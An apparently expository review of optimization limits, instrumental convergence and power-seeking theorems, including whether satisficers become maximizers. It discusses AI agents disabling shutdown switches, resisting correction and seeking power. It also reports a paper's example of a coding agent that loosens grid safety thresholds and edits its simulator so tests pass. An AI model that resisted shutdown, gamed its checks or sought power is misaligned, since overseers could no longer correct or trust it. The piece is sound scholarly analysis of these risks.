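In their theoretical construction, the proxy scores each answer at its expected true reward, given the data. Optimizing this proxy too hard wastes effort but doesn't lower the true reward on average. Scoring answers this way is the Bayesian remedy for regressional Goodhart, and it works as long as the model's assumptions hold. The true reward declines on average only if the proxy's high scores differ from the expected true reward of the answers that receive them.

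This suggests correcting the score while keeping the argmax. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tests this on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. With ordinary best-of-n, accuracy rises and then falls as $n$ grows. With a pessimistic correction, which lowers an option's score when its value is uncertain, accuracy keeps improving over the range tested. The system still takes the highest-scoring answer from a growing set, so maximizing isn't sufficient for the failure, just as it isn't necessary.

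### Should there be a limit on optimization?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue for a principled limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI. Unusually, they begin by denying that training produces maximizers. A trained model falls short of its objective because it can represent only some functions, its training data is limited, and the search for good parameters is imperfect. The objective is also only a proxy for what the developers want. They then apply the results on tails. Developers can't write down the true goal, so they can't measure the tail of the error or find out in advance where more optimization starts to do harm. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers should stop early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict the model's capacity.

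This argument avoids the equivocation on "optimizer", because selecting the top fraction of models by proxy score doesn't require anything to be a maximizer. It is weaker on how likely the harm is. Maier and colleagues call the strong outcome a "plausible default" because the error can grow in every direction the proxy leaves open. They also concede that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions. Some of those families never reach a breaking point, and in another it comes when selecting the top one in four million. Nobody has worked out what fraction a real training run corresponds to, so it is hard to say how likely training is to select that strongly.

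An unknown breaking point also makes the limit hard to set, because a safety margin has to be measured from that point. If the true value in the 0-to-100 example kept rising until 90, stopping at 8 would give up 82 points needlessly.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) offers a different kind of support for a limit. It studies an agent that knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, where the reward depends only on outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, the designer could avoid catastrophe only by supplying an impractically large amount of information about what people value. In the paper's example, a coding agent manages a power grid and is rewarded for few outages. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes the tests.

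Unlike the results on thresholds, this theorem is about a true maximizer, so it doesn't cover an agent that tries policies one by one and stops at a good enough score. Its basic version also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives the agent no information about any other. An extension lets the agent generalize within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. Marklund and colleagues add "Goldilocks' Law", which says that under a mild condition, however little information the designer supplies, optimizing some proxy by some positive amount is better than not optimizing at all. This result supports limiting optimization, but it doesn't help set the limit because it doesn't identify that amount.

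In experiments, researchers find the limit by watching an independent measure. Aouad and colleagues could pick the best $n$ for each proxy because they could check the results against the gold model. Developers can similarly use expert reviews or fresh human ratings, but these are also proxies, and they can track quality only on tasks that people can judge.

They also have to be able to recover from going too far. The charity can find its program's breaking point by sending one terrible email, then apologize to its donors. Maier and colleagues worry about systems that would resist correction once past the breaking point, leaving no second attempt. They expect this resistance because of instrumental convergence, so the case for a strict limit depends on whether that thesis holds for systems that are not maximizers.

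## Does instrumental convergence need a true maximizer?

An agent doesn't have to be a maximizer to benefit from staying switched on or from having more resources. If a satisficer's best plan isn't yet good enough, it has much the same reasons as a maximizer to improve its position. It can lose those reasons once it has a plan that is good enough. Some theorems count how many goals favour keeping options open, which can make maximizing seem irrelevant here, but they don't measure how far an agent would go to keep those options.

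### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, predicts that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies they will show unless someone deliberately counteracts them. He argues that a system that seeks goals has a reason to model and improve itself. A self-improving system will then want to clarify its goals, write them as a utility function, and come as close as it can to rational economic behaviour. Almost any such system, in his view, will protect its utility function from changes, protect itself from harm, and acquire resources.

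Maximizing enters when the system turns its goals into a utility function. *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the text of a talk by Omohundro, gives the example of a chess program that can also play checkers. It has to decide which game to play, so it needs some way to weigh one against the other, and a utility function provides one. But a program that wins ten games of chess and then switches to checkers has also resolved the conflict, without trying to get the most out of either game. (Whether such a program would rewrite itself as a maximizer is a matter for the next section.)

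*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) relies less on self-improvement. An agent with a goal for the future can often make success more likely by still being around to act, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. It also has a reason to keep its present goals, because a future self with different goals would work towards those instead. Neither reason requires a maximizer, and Bostrom claims only that agents with goals for the future would care about survival "to some degree". A footnote describes filing a tax return as a fairly convergent goal for people today, because it prevents trouble that would interfere with many other goals. People stop once they have filed the year's return, so a goal can be convergent even if agents pursue it only to a limited extent.

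Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* defines convergence in terms of maximizing. It calls a strategy convergent if the best policies for most briefly describable goals are likely to use it. One of its examples is a superintelligence that only wants to keep a button pressed for as long as possible. The example depends on the words "as long as possible", since a system that had to keep the button pressed for only an hour could put a brick on it.

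### Ten paperclips

Suppose a machine's utility is 1 if it has made exactly ten paperclips and 0 otherwise, and it is 99% sure that it has succeeded. A maximizer will still take a free camera that raises its certainty to 99.9%, but an agent that only needs to be 95% sure can stop at 99%.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If promoting a goal means making success more probable, the camera promotes both the maximizer's goal and the satisficer's. Goal Realization, the claim that certain means would help with many goals, therefore holds for the satisficer too, but only the maximizer is bound to act on it.

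Shutdown works the same way. Say the machine succeeds 99% of the time if nobody interrupts it, and people switch it off early with probability $s$. Its chance of success is then

$$0.99\,(1 - s)$$

which stays above 95% as long as $s$ is below about 4%. If the risk of shutdown is 3%, the threshold agent has a 96% chance of success and can leave the switch alone. If the risk is 10%, its chance is only 89%, so it has to look for a better plan, and disabling the switch may be the easiest one to find. A maximizer that can disable the switch at no cost will do so however small the risk is.

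The threshold agent can leave the switch alone, but it might not. As in Armstrong's button example, plans that do more than the job requires also meet the threshold, and one of those plans could include disabling the switch.

A maximizer can also stop acquiring resources if taking them carries a penalty, like the tenant who paid for each viewing. If the penalty is 0.002 units of utility per camera, the machine takes the first camera, which adds 0.009, but not the second, which would add only 0.0009. This works only if the penalty reflects everything people lose when the machine takes something, which is hard to arrange.

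### From optimal policies to retargetable ones

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues turned the informal argument into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They studied *Markov decision processes*, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward $R$ that depends on the state. Later rewards count for less, by a factor $\gamma$ per step. They define the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions, of the best score that the agent could get from there. Thorstad gives the definition as

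$$\text{Power}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s, \gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s, \gamma)$ is the total discounted reward of the best policy starting from state $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because power concerns what the agent can do next, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

The running example comes from the video game Pac-Man. Suppose Pac-Man can turn left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can choose an apple or a cherry. Whichever outcome he reaches is permanent. If each outcome's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, death is worth 1/2 on average and the better fruit 2/3. Turning right therefore gives him more power.

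"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves, roughly, that if the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of the futures available after another, the first action is optimal for at least as many reward functions. Shutdown usually leaves only one future, in which the agent stays off, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. But the theorem covers only optimal agents, and real agents in complicated environments usually aren't optimal.

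In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) found that agents don't have to be optimal for this kind of result to hold. It is enough that they are retargetable, which means that changing a parameter, such as the utility function, redirects them to other outcomes. The results cover any rule that chooses among options purely by their expected utilities, including maximizing expected utility, minimizing it, satisficing, and only tending to prefer better options. This seems to give premise 2 the repair it needed by replacing "maximizer" with a much weaker condition.

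### The counting proof

Let $u$ be a utility function over $d$ outcomes. Its *orbit* is the set of all the functions you can get by shuffling its values among the outcomes:

$$S_d \cdot u = \{\phi \cdot u : \phi \in S_d\}$$

where $S_d$ contains every permutation of the outcomes. With three different values, the orbit has six members. Let $A$ and $B$ be two sets of outcomes, such as dying and surviving, and let $p(A \mid u)$ be the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in $A$ when its utility function is $u$. Call a function "$A$-favouring" if it makes $A$ more likely than $B$, and "$B$-favouring" if it makes $B$ more likely than $A$.

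A decision rule is *n-retargetable* from $A$ to $B$ if, for each orbit, there are $n$ permutations $\phi_1, \ldots, \phi_n$ that meet three conditions:

1. Each permutation turns every $A$-favouring function into a $B$-favouring one.
2. The resulting functions are all in the set of utility functions under consideration.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same function, even from different $A$-favouring functions.

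Now suppose that an orbit contains $m$ functions that favour $A$. A permutation can be undone, so $\phi_1$ turns these $m$ functions into $m$ different functions, all of which favour $B$. The same goes for $\phi_2$ and the rest, and by the third condition none of their results overlap. The orbit therefore contains at least $nm$ functions that favour $B$:

$$|\{B\text{-favouring}\}| \;\ge\; n \cdot |\{A\text{-favouring}\}|$$

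The proof never asks how the agent decides. It needs only the fact that swapping utilities would redirect the agent.

### Pac-Man with utilities 10, 5 and 0

Let the three utilities be 10, 5 and 0. A maximizer takes the outcome worth 10. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random between the outcomes worth 10 and 5. The table gives the probability that Pac-Man survives:

| Death | Apple | Cherry | Maximizer | Satisficer | Random choice |
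|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| **Average** | | | **2/3** | **2/3** | **2/3** |

The maximizer dies in the first two rows. Swapping the values of death and apple in those rows gives the third and fifth, and swapping death and cherry gives the sixth and fourth. These are four different functions, and the maximizer survives under all of them, so it is 2-retargetable from death to survival.

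The satisficer is certain to survive under two of the six permutations and has even odds under the other four. Turner and Tadepalli write in their caption that survival is strictly more likely than death under two thirds of the permutations for the satisficer too, but by their own figures this is true of only one third, and the rest are ties. The theorem still holds, because it requires only that at least twice as many permutations favor survival as favor death, and no permutation favors death.

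The averages are equal because all three rules ignore the outcomes' names. Over the six permutations, every outcome gets every position in the ranking equally often, so each has the same average probability of being chosen, which is 1/3. The agent survives in two of the three outcomes, so its average chance of survival is two thirds under any of the rules. The same is true of a minimizer, which always picks the worst outcome. If there were 99 ways to survive and one way to die, all of these agents would survive 99% of the time on average.

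The theorem therefore depends on how many goals favor survival. Optimizing harder doesn't change the average chance of survival across the six goals, only the chance under each one. The maximizer always survives under four goals and never under the other two, whereas the random agent has the same chance under all six. If power-seeking means choosing outcomes from the larger set, an agent that chooses an outcome at random seeks power as much, on average, as a perfect maximizer.

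The count in the table also leaves out how much an agent would give up for power, which matters a great deal to anyone it might sacrifice. Suppose death is worth 5 points, the apple 10 and the cherry 0, and Pac-Man loses $c$ points by escaping the ghost. The maximizer escapes if $c$ is less than 5. The satisficer escapes half the time as long as $c$ is no more than 7, since the apple is still acceptable. The random agent escapes two thirds of the time whatever $c$ is.

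The random agent is also more capable than it sounds. In the harder video game that Turner and Tadepalli analyse, it picks a final outcome at random and then follows a policy that achieves it. They compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. The results therefore replace the assumption that an agent maximizes with the assumption that it can reach whatever outcome its rule selects, so they don't show that incompetent systems would seek power.

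### Copies, not just more options

The set of survival options must contain *copies* of the other set, not just be larger. That is, swapping some outcomes' labels must turn the smaller set into part of the larger one. For example, suppose Pac-Man can't choose a fruit directly. If he turns right, he can use one machine that gives him an apple 70% of the time and a cherry 30%, or another with the odds reversed. Suppose also that the utilities are 10, 8 and 0.

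If death is worth 8 and the fruits are worth 10 and 0, the better machine has an expected utility of only

$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0 = 7$$

so a maximizer chooses death. It also chooses death when death is worth 10, and it survives only when death is worth 0. It therefore dies under four of the six permutations, although there are two ways to survive and one way to die. No swap of labels can turn a certain death into a 70/30 gamble, so the theorem doesn't apply.

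The theorem applies less readily to acquiring resources than to avoiding shutdown. Shutdown leaves the agent with one guaranteed future, and almost any set of richer futures includes a guaranteed one. More money or land, however, may add gambles while removing guaranteed outcomes.

### What counts as an outcome

The count also depends on what the utility function is about. Turner and Tadepalli's harder game is *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player explores a temple full of traps. The player's first action can be up, down, left, right or jump. Suppose the player dies unless it is down. If the reward depends on the first action, four out of five permutations of five different rewards favour some other action, and the player dies. If the reward depends on where the player ends up, most permutations favour going down and surviving. The "most goals" argument therefore gives opposite predictions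 for the same world.

Thorstad's "Dreamland" example relies on a similar weakness. It replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might count sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorem implies that most permutations favour going to Dreamland. One response is to accept this, in which case engineers have an easy way to make agents safe. Another is to say that an intelligent agent wouldn't care which sheep it was counting. But then you can't infer much about what an agent will do from the number of states in a model, and the argument about shutdown relied on that number.

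A defender could reply that the futures that shutdown rules out differ in ways that matter for plausible goals, while the states of Dreamland don't. This seems right, but it is a claim about which goals are plausible, and the theorem was supposed to hold without any such claim.

### Goals that people would actually specify

The second condition of n-retargetability requires the shuffled functions to be in the set under consideration. This is trivially true if the set contains every possible utility function. But people specify objectives by a few features, such as the number of parcels delivered, and a developer wouldn't write a function that assigns values to individual world states at random.

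Turner and Tadepalli partly address this. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, far more screens are visible after leaving the first room than before, so the guaranteed ratio $n$ is enormous if the reward can depend on the exact final screen. They then consider a more realistic reward that gives a fixed number of points for each key, sword, torch and amulet. A good learning algorithm is still retargetable, because a player that stays in the first room for a key would leave for a sword if the two items' points were swapped. But Turner and Tadepalli claim only one such swap here, so the guaranteed ratio falls to 1, and leaving is favoured at least as often as staying.

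"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" also observes that a weak algorithm may not be retargetable at all. DQN never learned to leave the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of reward could have made it leave. Go-Explore, which was built for exploration, probably could have learned to leave under many rewards. The paper concludes that better training methods will tend to be more retargetable. This suggests that competence, rather than exact maximization, would make instrumental convergence relevant to real systems.

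### From most goals to likely goals

Even if most goals in an orbit favour power, an agent's goal may be an exception. Suppose training gives Pac-Man one of the two death-preferring utility functions 95% of the time. A maximizer then survives only 5% of the time, although four of the six permutations favour survival. To conclude that an agent is likely to seek power because most goals in the orbit favour it, you have to assume that training is about as likely to produce a shuffled version of a goal as the original.

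Thorstad doubts this. He imagines that he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and that he values these options at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Most permutations of these numbers would give a crime the highest value, but that doesn't mean he only narrowly avoided becoming a criminal. His values came from a process that made some permutations much more likely than others, and adding more possible crimes to the list wouldn't change that. He argues that the same could be true of an AI that learned its values from reasonably good training data.

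The theorem's relevance therefore depends on how training errors change an agent's goals. If errors scatter the goals widely, permutations are a crude but usable model of the errors, and the theorem gives cause for concern. But permutations are a bad model if errors usually produce something close to the intended goal. We can't tell from the theorem which is true, because its model doesn't include training data or learning.

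Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results don't prove that people will build unaligned, power-seeking agents. They list situations in which the results are not concerning, such as when the AI is aligned or its decisions are not retargetable. But they speculate that if different rewards train different internal goals into an agent, advanced training will produce power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward.

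### How much power?

Thorstad's main objection is that Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents would pursue the same means, isn't strong enough to support predictions of disaster. Such predictions require what he calls *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, the claim that many agents would pursue those means so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Many people want money, but few rob banks to get it, and hardly any want to rule the world.

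Concern for other people's welfare is a different restraint from satisficing. A maximizer whose utility function gives that welfare enough weight won't rob the bank either, while a satisficer that gives it no weight might, if robbery was the first acceptable plan it found. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which may seek power without destroying every competitor, partly because they may value the welfare of people elsewhere at least modestly.

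How much an agent must care about people to avoid harming them depends partly on how it chooses. A maximizer trades its concerns off against each other, so a small concern for people protects them only until the gains from harming them outweigh it. An agent that treats "no serious harm to people" as a constraint doesn't make this trade, and neither does one that is satisfied before the gains get that large. Maximizing is therefore most dangerous when the agent's goal always has use for more resources and the agent cares too little about people.

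Thorstad also objects that the 2021 paper argues for the wrong conclusion. The paper is mostly about avoiding shutdown, which explains why a system already trying to disempower people would be hard to stop, but not why it would try in the first place. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but gave little argument for this. Keeping options open might even favour leaving people alone, since a world without them offers fewer agents to interact with.

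He also argues that advanced systems are unlikely to have badly distorted goals. As evidence, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what it does during a long task. But it does show that a system can interpret an instruction to act "as quickly as possible" without treating speed as the only thing that matters.

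### Tarsney's defence for expected-utility maximizers

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the thesis. He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, and calls this a substantive assumption. He also assumes that we know nothing about the agent's final goals, so he draws its utility function from a probability distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no region of utility functions, and almost never makes the agent indifferent to everything.

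A *lottery* is a probability distribution over outcomes, and a position gives an agent more power if it offers a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney makes "wider" precise in four ways and proves a result for each:

| How position X compares with position Y | Will the agent choose X over Y? |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more | More likely than not |
| X extends Y's range in every direction | Almost certainly |
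| X offers a relabelled copy of every lottery that Y offers, and more | At least as likely as not |
| X extends a relabelled copy of Y's range in every direction | More likely than not |

Survival usually fits the first or second row, because a dead agent has only one lottery available and a living agent could usually get about the same one by doing nothing. In the second row, the agent would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach the more powerful position.

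Real choices rarely fit any of the rows, because each option usually opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one such an agent is more likely to choose. His proof compares two kinds of influence, a veto and a boost. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The veto lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The boost lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 25%, with the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 gets an expected utility of 1 from the veto and about 0.92 from the boost. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 gets about 0.11 from the veto and 0.25 from the boost. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on how many of the outcomes the agent values.

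The ranking problem matters less when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Most maximizers would find such power attractive, unless they already expect to do very well or would have to give up too much to pursue it. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict relatively little in a world where no agent has a realistic chance of getting close to such power.

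These results don't carry over to satisficers unchanged. A satisficer might accept any position from which it can reach an expected utility of 0.8. If X and the other position both allow that, the wider range in X gives it no reason to choose X. If only X does, it must choose X, and it may take a serious risk to get there. For such an agent, near-absolute power is one of many acceptable positions, unless nothing less would be enough.

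Tarsney adds that seeking power doesn't always mean taking it from others. If friends ordering a pizza would each accept any topping another suggested, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict starts when they want different toppings and won't give way.

### Gallow on random desires

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also assumes that an agent's desires are random, but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Instrumental rationality does bias such an agent towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. But these biases don't include most of the means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and Gallow concludes that they give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

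Part of the disagreement arises because Gallow compares pairs of complete plans, while Turner compares first moves. If the value of each outcome is drawn independently from the same symmetric distribution, any complete plan is as likely to be better than another plan as it is to be worse. For Pac-Man, the apple has a 1/2 chance of being better than death, and so does the cherry. But turning right leaves him both options, and the chance that at least one of them is better than death is 2/3. The two results are therefore compatible.

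But an option that leaves more choices later can be less safe. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Many more plans begin with playing than with the safe option, so an agent that picks a whole plan in advance based on random desires is more likely to play.

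The independence assumption is also questionable. An agent that wants paperclips values nearly all worlds with many paperclips, so learning how much it values one such world tells you a lot about the others. A model with random, unrelated desires doesn't capture how useful this agent would find a machine that makes all such worlds easier to reach. Tarsney doesn't assume independence, which is one reason his results cover more kinds of goals.

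*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the bias towards keeping one's desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

### What the theorems' authors came to think

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), a dissertation, includes both sets of theorems and draws a strong conclusion from them. It predicts that most formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world, on the grounds that most objectives are "best optimized" by gaining power and resources. This claim concerns the best way to pursue an objective, so it applies most directly to a system that looks for the best way.

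Turner and Tadepalli warn in a footnote that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce agents that try to maximize their reward. Reward changes a network during training, and the resulting network may pursue something else or nothing in particular. If so, a theorem about most reward functions applies to trained agents only to the extent that changing the reward would change what they do after training.

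Turner later said that the 2021 paper relied heavily on the mistaken idea that reward is the agent's goal, and called the study of optimal policies a red herring for alignment, but still valued the theorems. In Turner's view, agents that choose by expected utility are hard to align because it is so easy to give them a bad goal, not because they maximize too hard. If so, giving a satisficer a good goal would be just as hard as giving a maximizer one. But the damage either agent does with a bad goal still depends on whether it stops seeking more once it has enough.

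## Do satisficers turn into maximizers?

If satisficers reliably turned into maximizers, premise 2 would eventually apply to them too, so it would hardly matter that training might produce only satisficers. Three claims about this change are easy to confuse. A satisficer *may* become a maximizer if its rule allows it. It *will* become one if its rule leads it to. And outside forces such as training or competition may *select* for maximizers, regardless of what any satisficer would choose for itself.

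### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong's 2011 post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, is about agents with an expected-utility threshold, which accept any option that averages at least $t$. The argument has three steps:

1. A maximizer of $U$ achieves at least as much expected $U$ as a satisficer in the same position.
2. An agent that can improve itself can easily rewrite itself.
3. So becoming a maximizer is an easy way for a satisficer to reach its threshold.

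Armstrong writes the first step as an inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a maximizer of } U \text{ exists}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a satisficer of } U \text{ exists}]$$

The maximizer always takes the option with the highest expected utility, and the satisficer sometimes takes a lower one. A commenter objects that a satisficer might prefer safer strategies than a maximizer would, and Armstrong answers that this caution is why it scores worse on expected $U$. Another commenter imagines a choice between 20 certain paperclips and a 90% chance of an astronomical number. The reply is that the gamble's average is also above the threshold, so the satisficer could just as easily take either. This is correct for an agent with a threshold on expected utility. But an agent that wants the best chance of at least 20 paperclips would do worse by handing over to the maximizer, which would take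 the gamble and cut that chance from 100% to 90%.

The inequality also assumes that nobody treats the agent differently for being a maximizer, as Armstrong notes. And it assumes that the two agents have the same information and computing ability. If a program compared all 3,628,800 routes on a slow computer, the parcels might arrive late.

On the second step, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) agrees that it would be hard to keep highly intelligent agents from finding ways to modify themselves, and concludes that designers should build agents that don't want to.

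The third step depends on the task. Armstrong suggests that if the satisficer's plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, it is easier for the satisficer to rewrite itself and leave the plan to the new maximizer. But someone still has to carry out the plan. If the task is to press a button, pressing it is simpler than rewriting anything. If the satisficer already has a good enough plan, it can follow that plan. The argument works best for a hard task with no known plan, and there the satisficer has to guess whether a maximizer would find one.

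### A game show with a threshold of nine

The commenter BruceyB gave a case where staying a satisficer isn't good enough. Sally, whose threshold is 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10.

Sally knows that she won't refuse the 9 clips, because they meet her threshold. Before the toss, her expected utility as a satisficer is therefore

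$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 8 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 9 = 8.5$$

which is too low. A maximizer would wait for the 10 clips, so if she rewrites herself as one before the toss, she expects

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 8 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 = 9$$

which is just enough. She rewrites herself.

This happens only for a narrow band of thresholds:

| Sally's threshold | If she wins the toss | Expected clips as a satisficer | Expected clips as a maximizer | Reason to rewrite? |
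|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 or less | Takes 9 | 8.5 | 9 | No, 8.5 is enough |
| Above 8.5, up to 9 | Takes 9 | 8.5 | 9 | Yes |
| Above 9, up to 10 | Refuses 9, gets 10 | 9 | 9 | No, it changes nothing |

Even inside the band, Sally doesn't have to become a maximizer. She could raise her threshold to 10 clips until the show is over, much as Simon's house seller used a different threshold each day. That also gives her an expected 9. So she has a reason to avoid settling too early, but becoming a permanent maximizer is only one way to do that. The worry is that her rule doesn't favour the smaller change over the larger one.

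### Choosing the whole policy in advance

Sally's difficulty comes from deciding one step at a time. Suppose that before the toss she compares whole policies, picks one that meets her threshold, and then follows it. "Take the 9 clips" averages 8.5 and "refuse the 9 clips" averages 9, so only the second meets her threshold. She therefore refuses the 9 clips, as a maximizer would, without changing her code.

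Philosophers call this *resolute choice*. *On The Independence Axiom* traces the theory to Edward McClennen, who proposed that an agent should evaluate the whole decision tree in advance, commit to the best plan and carry it out without reconsidering. The drawback is that Sally has to refuse the 9 clips when the host offers them, even though they meet her standard, because of a coin toss that is already over.

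Armstrong added this point to the post and concluded that satisficers of this kind would behave as maximizers anyway in many situations. They might also rewrite themselves as a precaution if they weren't sure of working out every good policy beforehand. But another commenter notes that a satisficer still differs from a maximizer when several policies pass the threshold, because it chooses among them by its old tie-breaking rule. With a threshold of 8.5, Sally could follow either policy. A satisficer that chooses whole policies is guaranteed to act like a maximizer only when the threshold is too high for any policy but the best.

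### Permission is not pressure

Several commenters asked about a satisficer that is already above its threshold. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would meet the threshold, whereas staying a satisficer might not. That is Sally's situation, but if staying a satisficer would also meet the threshold, the agent has two acceptable options and no reason to prefer rewriting itself.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) proves a related result about agents that already choose the best policy. Such an agent won't modify itself if it has enough computing power, its environment can affect it only through what it observes, and it makes changes only for a strict improvement. The last condition seems reasonable, since rewriting takes effort. A designer could similarly require a satisficer to keep its present code unless that code would miss the threshold. Sally could still rewrite herself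 under this rule, but a satisficer with an easy job could not.

Without such a rule, turning into a maximizer may be one of many acceptable plans, as it was for Armstrong's agent with the button. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes satisficing as "reflectively consistent" but not "reflectively stable", meaning that a satisficer approves of its own way of choosing but approves of other ways too. (Sally is an exception to the first half, because she has good reason to disapprove of hers.)

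In 2017 Armstrong explained why the change goes only one way. If one policy has a higher expected utility than another, a maximizer must choose the better one, and a satisficer may choose it because it meets the satisficer's threshold whenever the worse one does. So maximizing is always compatible with satisficing, but a maximizer would refuse to become a satisficer if it expected to lose utility by doing so.

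A change that is merely permitted can become likely if the agent has enough opportunities to make it. Suppose a satisficer keeps rewriting itself, choosing at random among acceptable versions, and 1% of those versions are maximizers. The chance that it is still a satisficer is about 37% after 100 rewrites and under 1% after 500. This happens only if the agent keeps changing its code for no reason, which the rule against idle rewriting would prevent.

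### Is the threshold part of the goal?

A later commenter thinks Armstrong built the conclusion into the set-up. The agent's utility is the number of paperclips, so more is always better, and the threshold is a separate restriction. The agent would therefore do better by its own utility function without the threshold. The commenter compares this to modelling an honest man as someone who wants as much money as possible but lives under laws he can switch off whenever he likes.

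The commenter would instead put the threshold inside the utility function. If utility stops rising once the expected number of clips reaches 9, the agent is indifferent between staying as it is and becoming a paperclip maximizer. If utility is 1 when the expected number is between 8 and 11 and 0 otherwise, the agent would strictly prefer not to become a paperclip maximizer, because a maximizer would push the expected number above 11.

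Armstrong replied that this was just a maximizer with a bounded utility function. He said that satisficers tend to become maximizers on one definition and already are maximizers on the other, and that the rest is a dispute about words. The commenter agreed, but perhaps too soon. Both of the proposed functions apply to the *expected* number of clips rather than the number in each outcome, and the gamble for $10^{101}$ paperclips showed how much that difference matters. The function with an upper limit also describes an agent that is not a maximizer of clips and does not want to become one.

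### Building a maximizer to do the work

Even if a satisficer can't change its own code, it can still build a maximizer. One commenter on Armstrong's post thinks this is the real problem. A simple way to get enough of something is often to create a helper that gathers as much of it as possible, and the helper may keep going after its maker is satisfied. Another commenter adds that the helper needn't be a maximizer to be dangerous, since a machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself could do immense damage without optimizing anything very well.

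Armstrong says it would be very tricky to write a rule that forbids an agent from unleashing a maximizer "or something similar." Part of the difficulty, according to Arbital, is that even installing a thermostat adds a little optimization to the world, and building a powerful AI to take over a tiresome job adds far more. The same problem arises in an agent's own reasoning, because whenever it has a list of good candidates, picking the highest-ranked one is as easy to program as picking one at random.

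A blanket ban on maximizing helpers would also rule out harmless tools. If a dispatcher needs a route under 60 km, she can use a program that finds the shortest one, and a 47 km result does no harm. That program is a maximizer, but it only chooses among orderings of ten parcels. A rule that allowed it but banned a program that could hijack the traffic lights would have to depend on what the helper can do as well as how it chooses.

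### Agents that want a score within a range

Armstrong published his own counterexamples six years after the original argument, in *Agents that don't become maximisers*. The paper considers agents that want expected utility to be neither too low nor too high and, more generally, agents that maximize $f(\mathbb{E}[U])$, where $f$ rises in some places and falls in others.

Say that three actions give utilities of 0, 5 and 10, and the agent wants an expected utility between 4 and 6. A random process will remove one action, and the agent must then choose between the other two. It picks a policy in advance, covering all three possible pairs. If it doesn't randomize, there are eight policies:

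| Choice from 0 and 5 | Choice from 5 and 10 | Choice from 10 and 0 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 8.33 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.67 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |
| **0** | **5** | **10** | **5** |
| **5** | **10** | **0** | **5** |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.67 |

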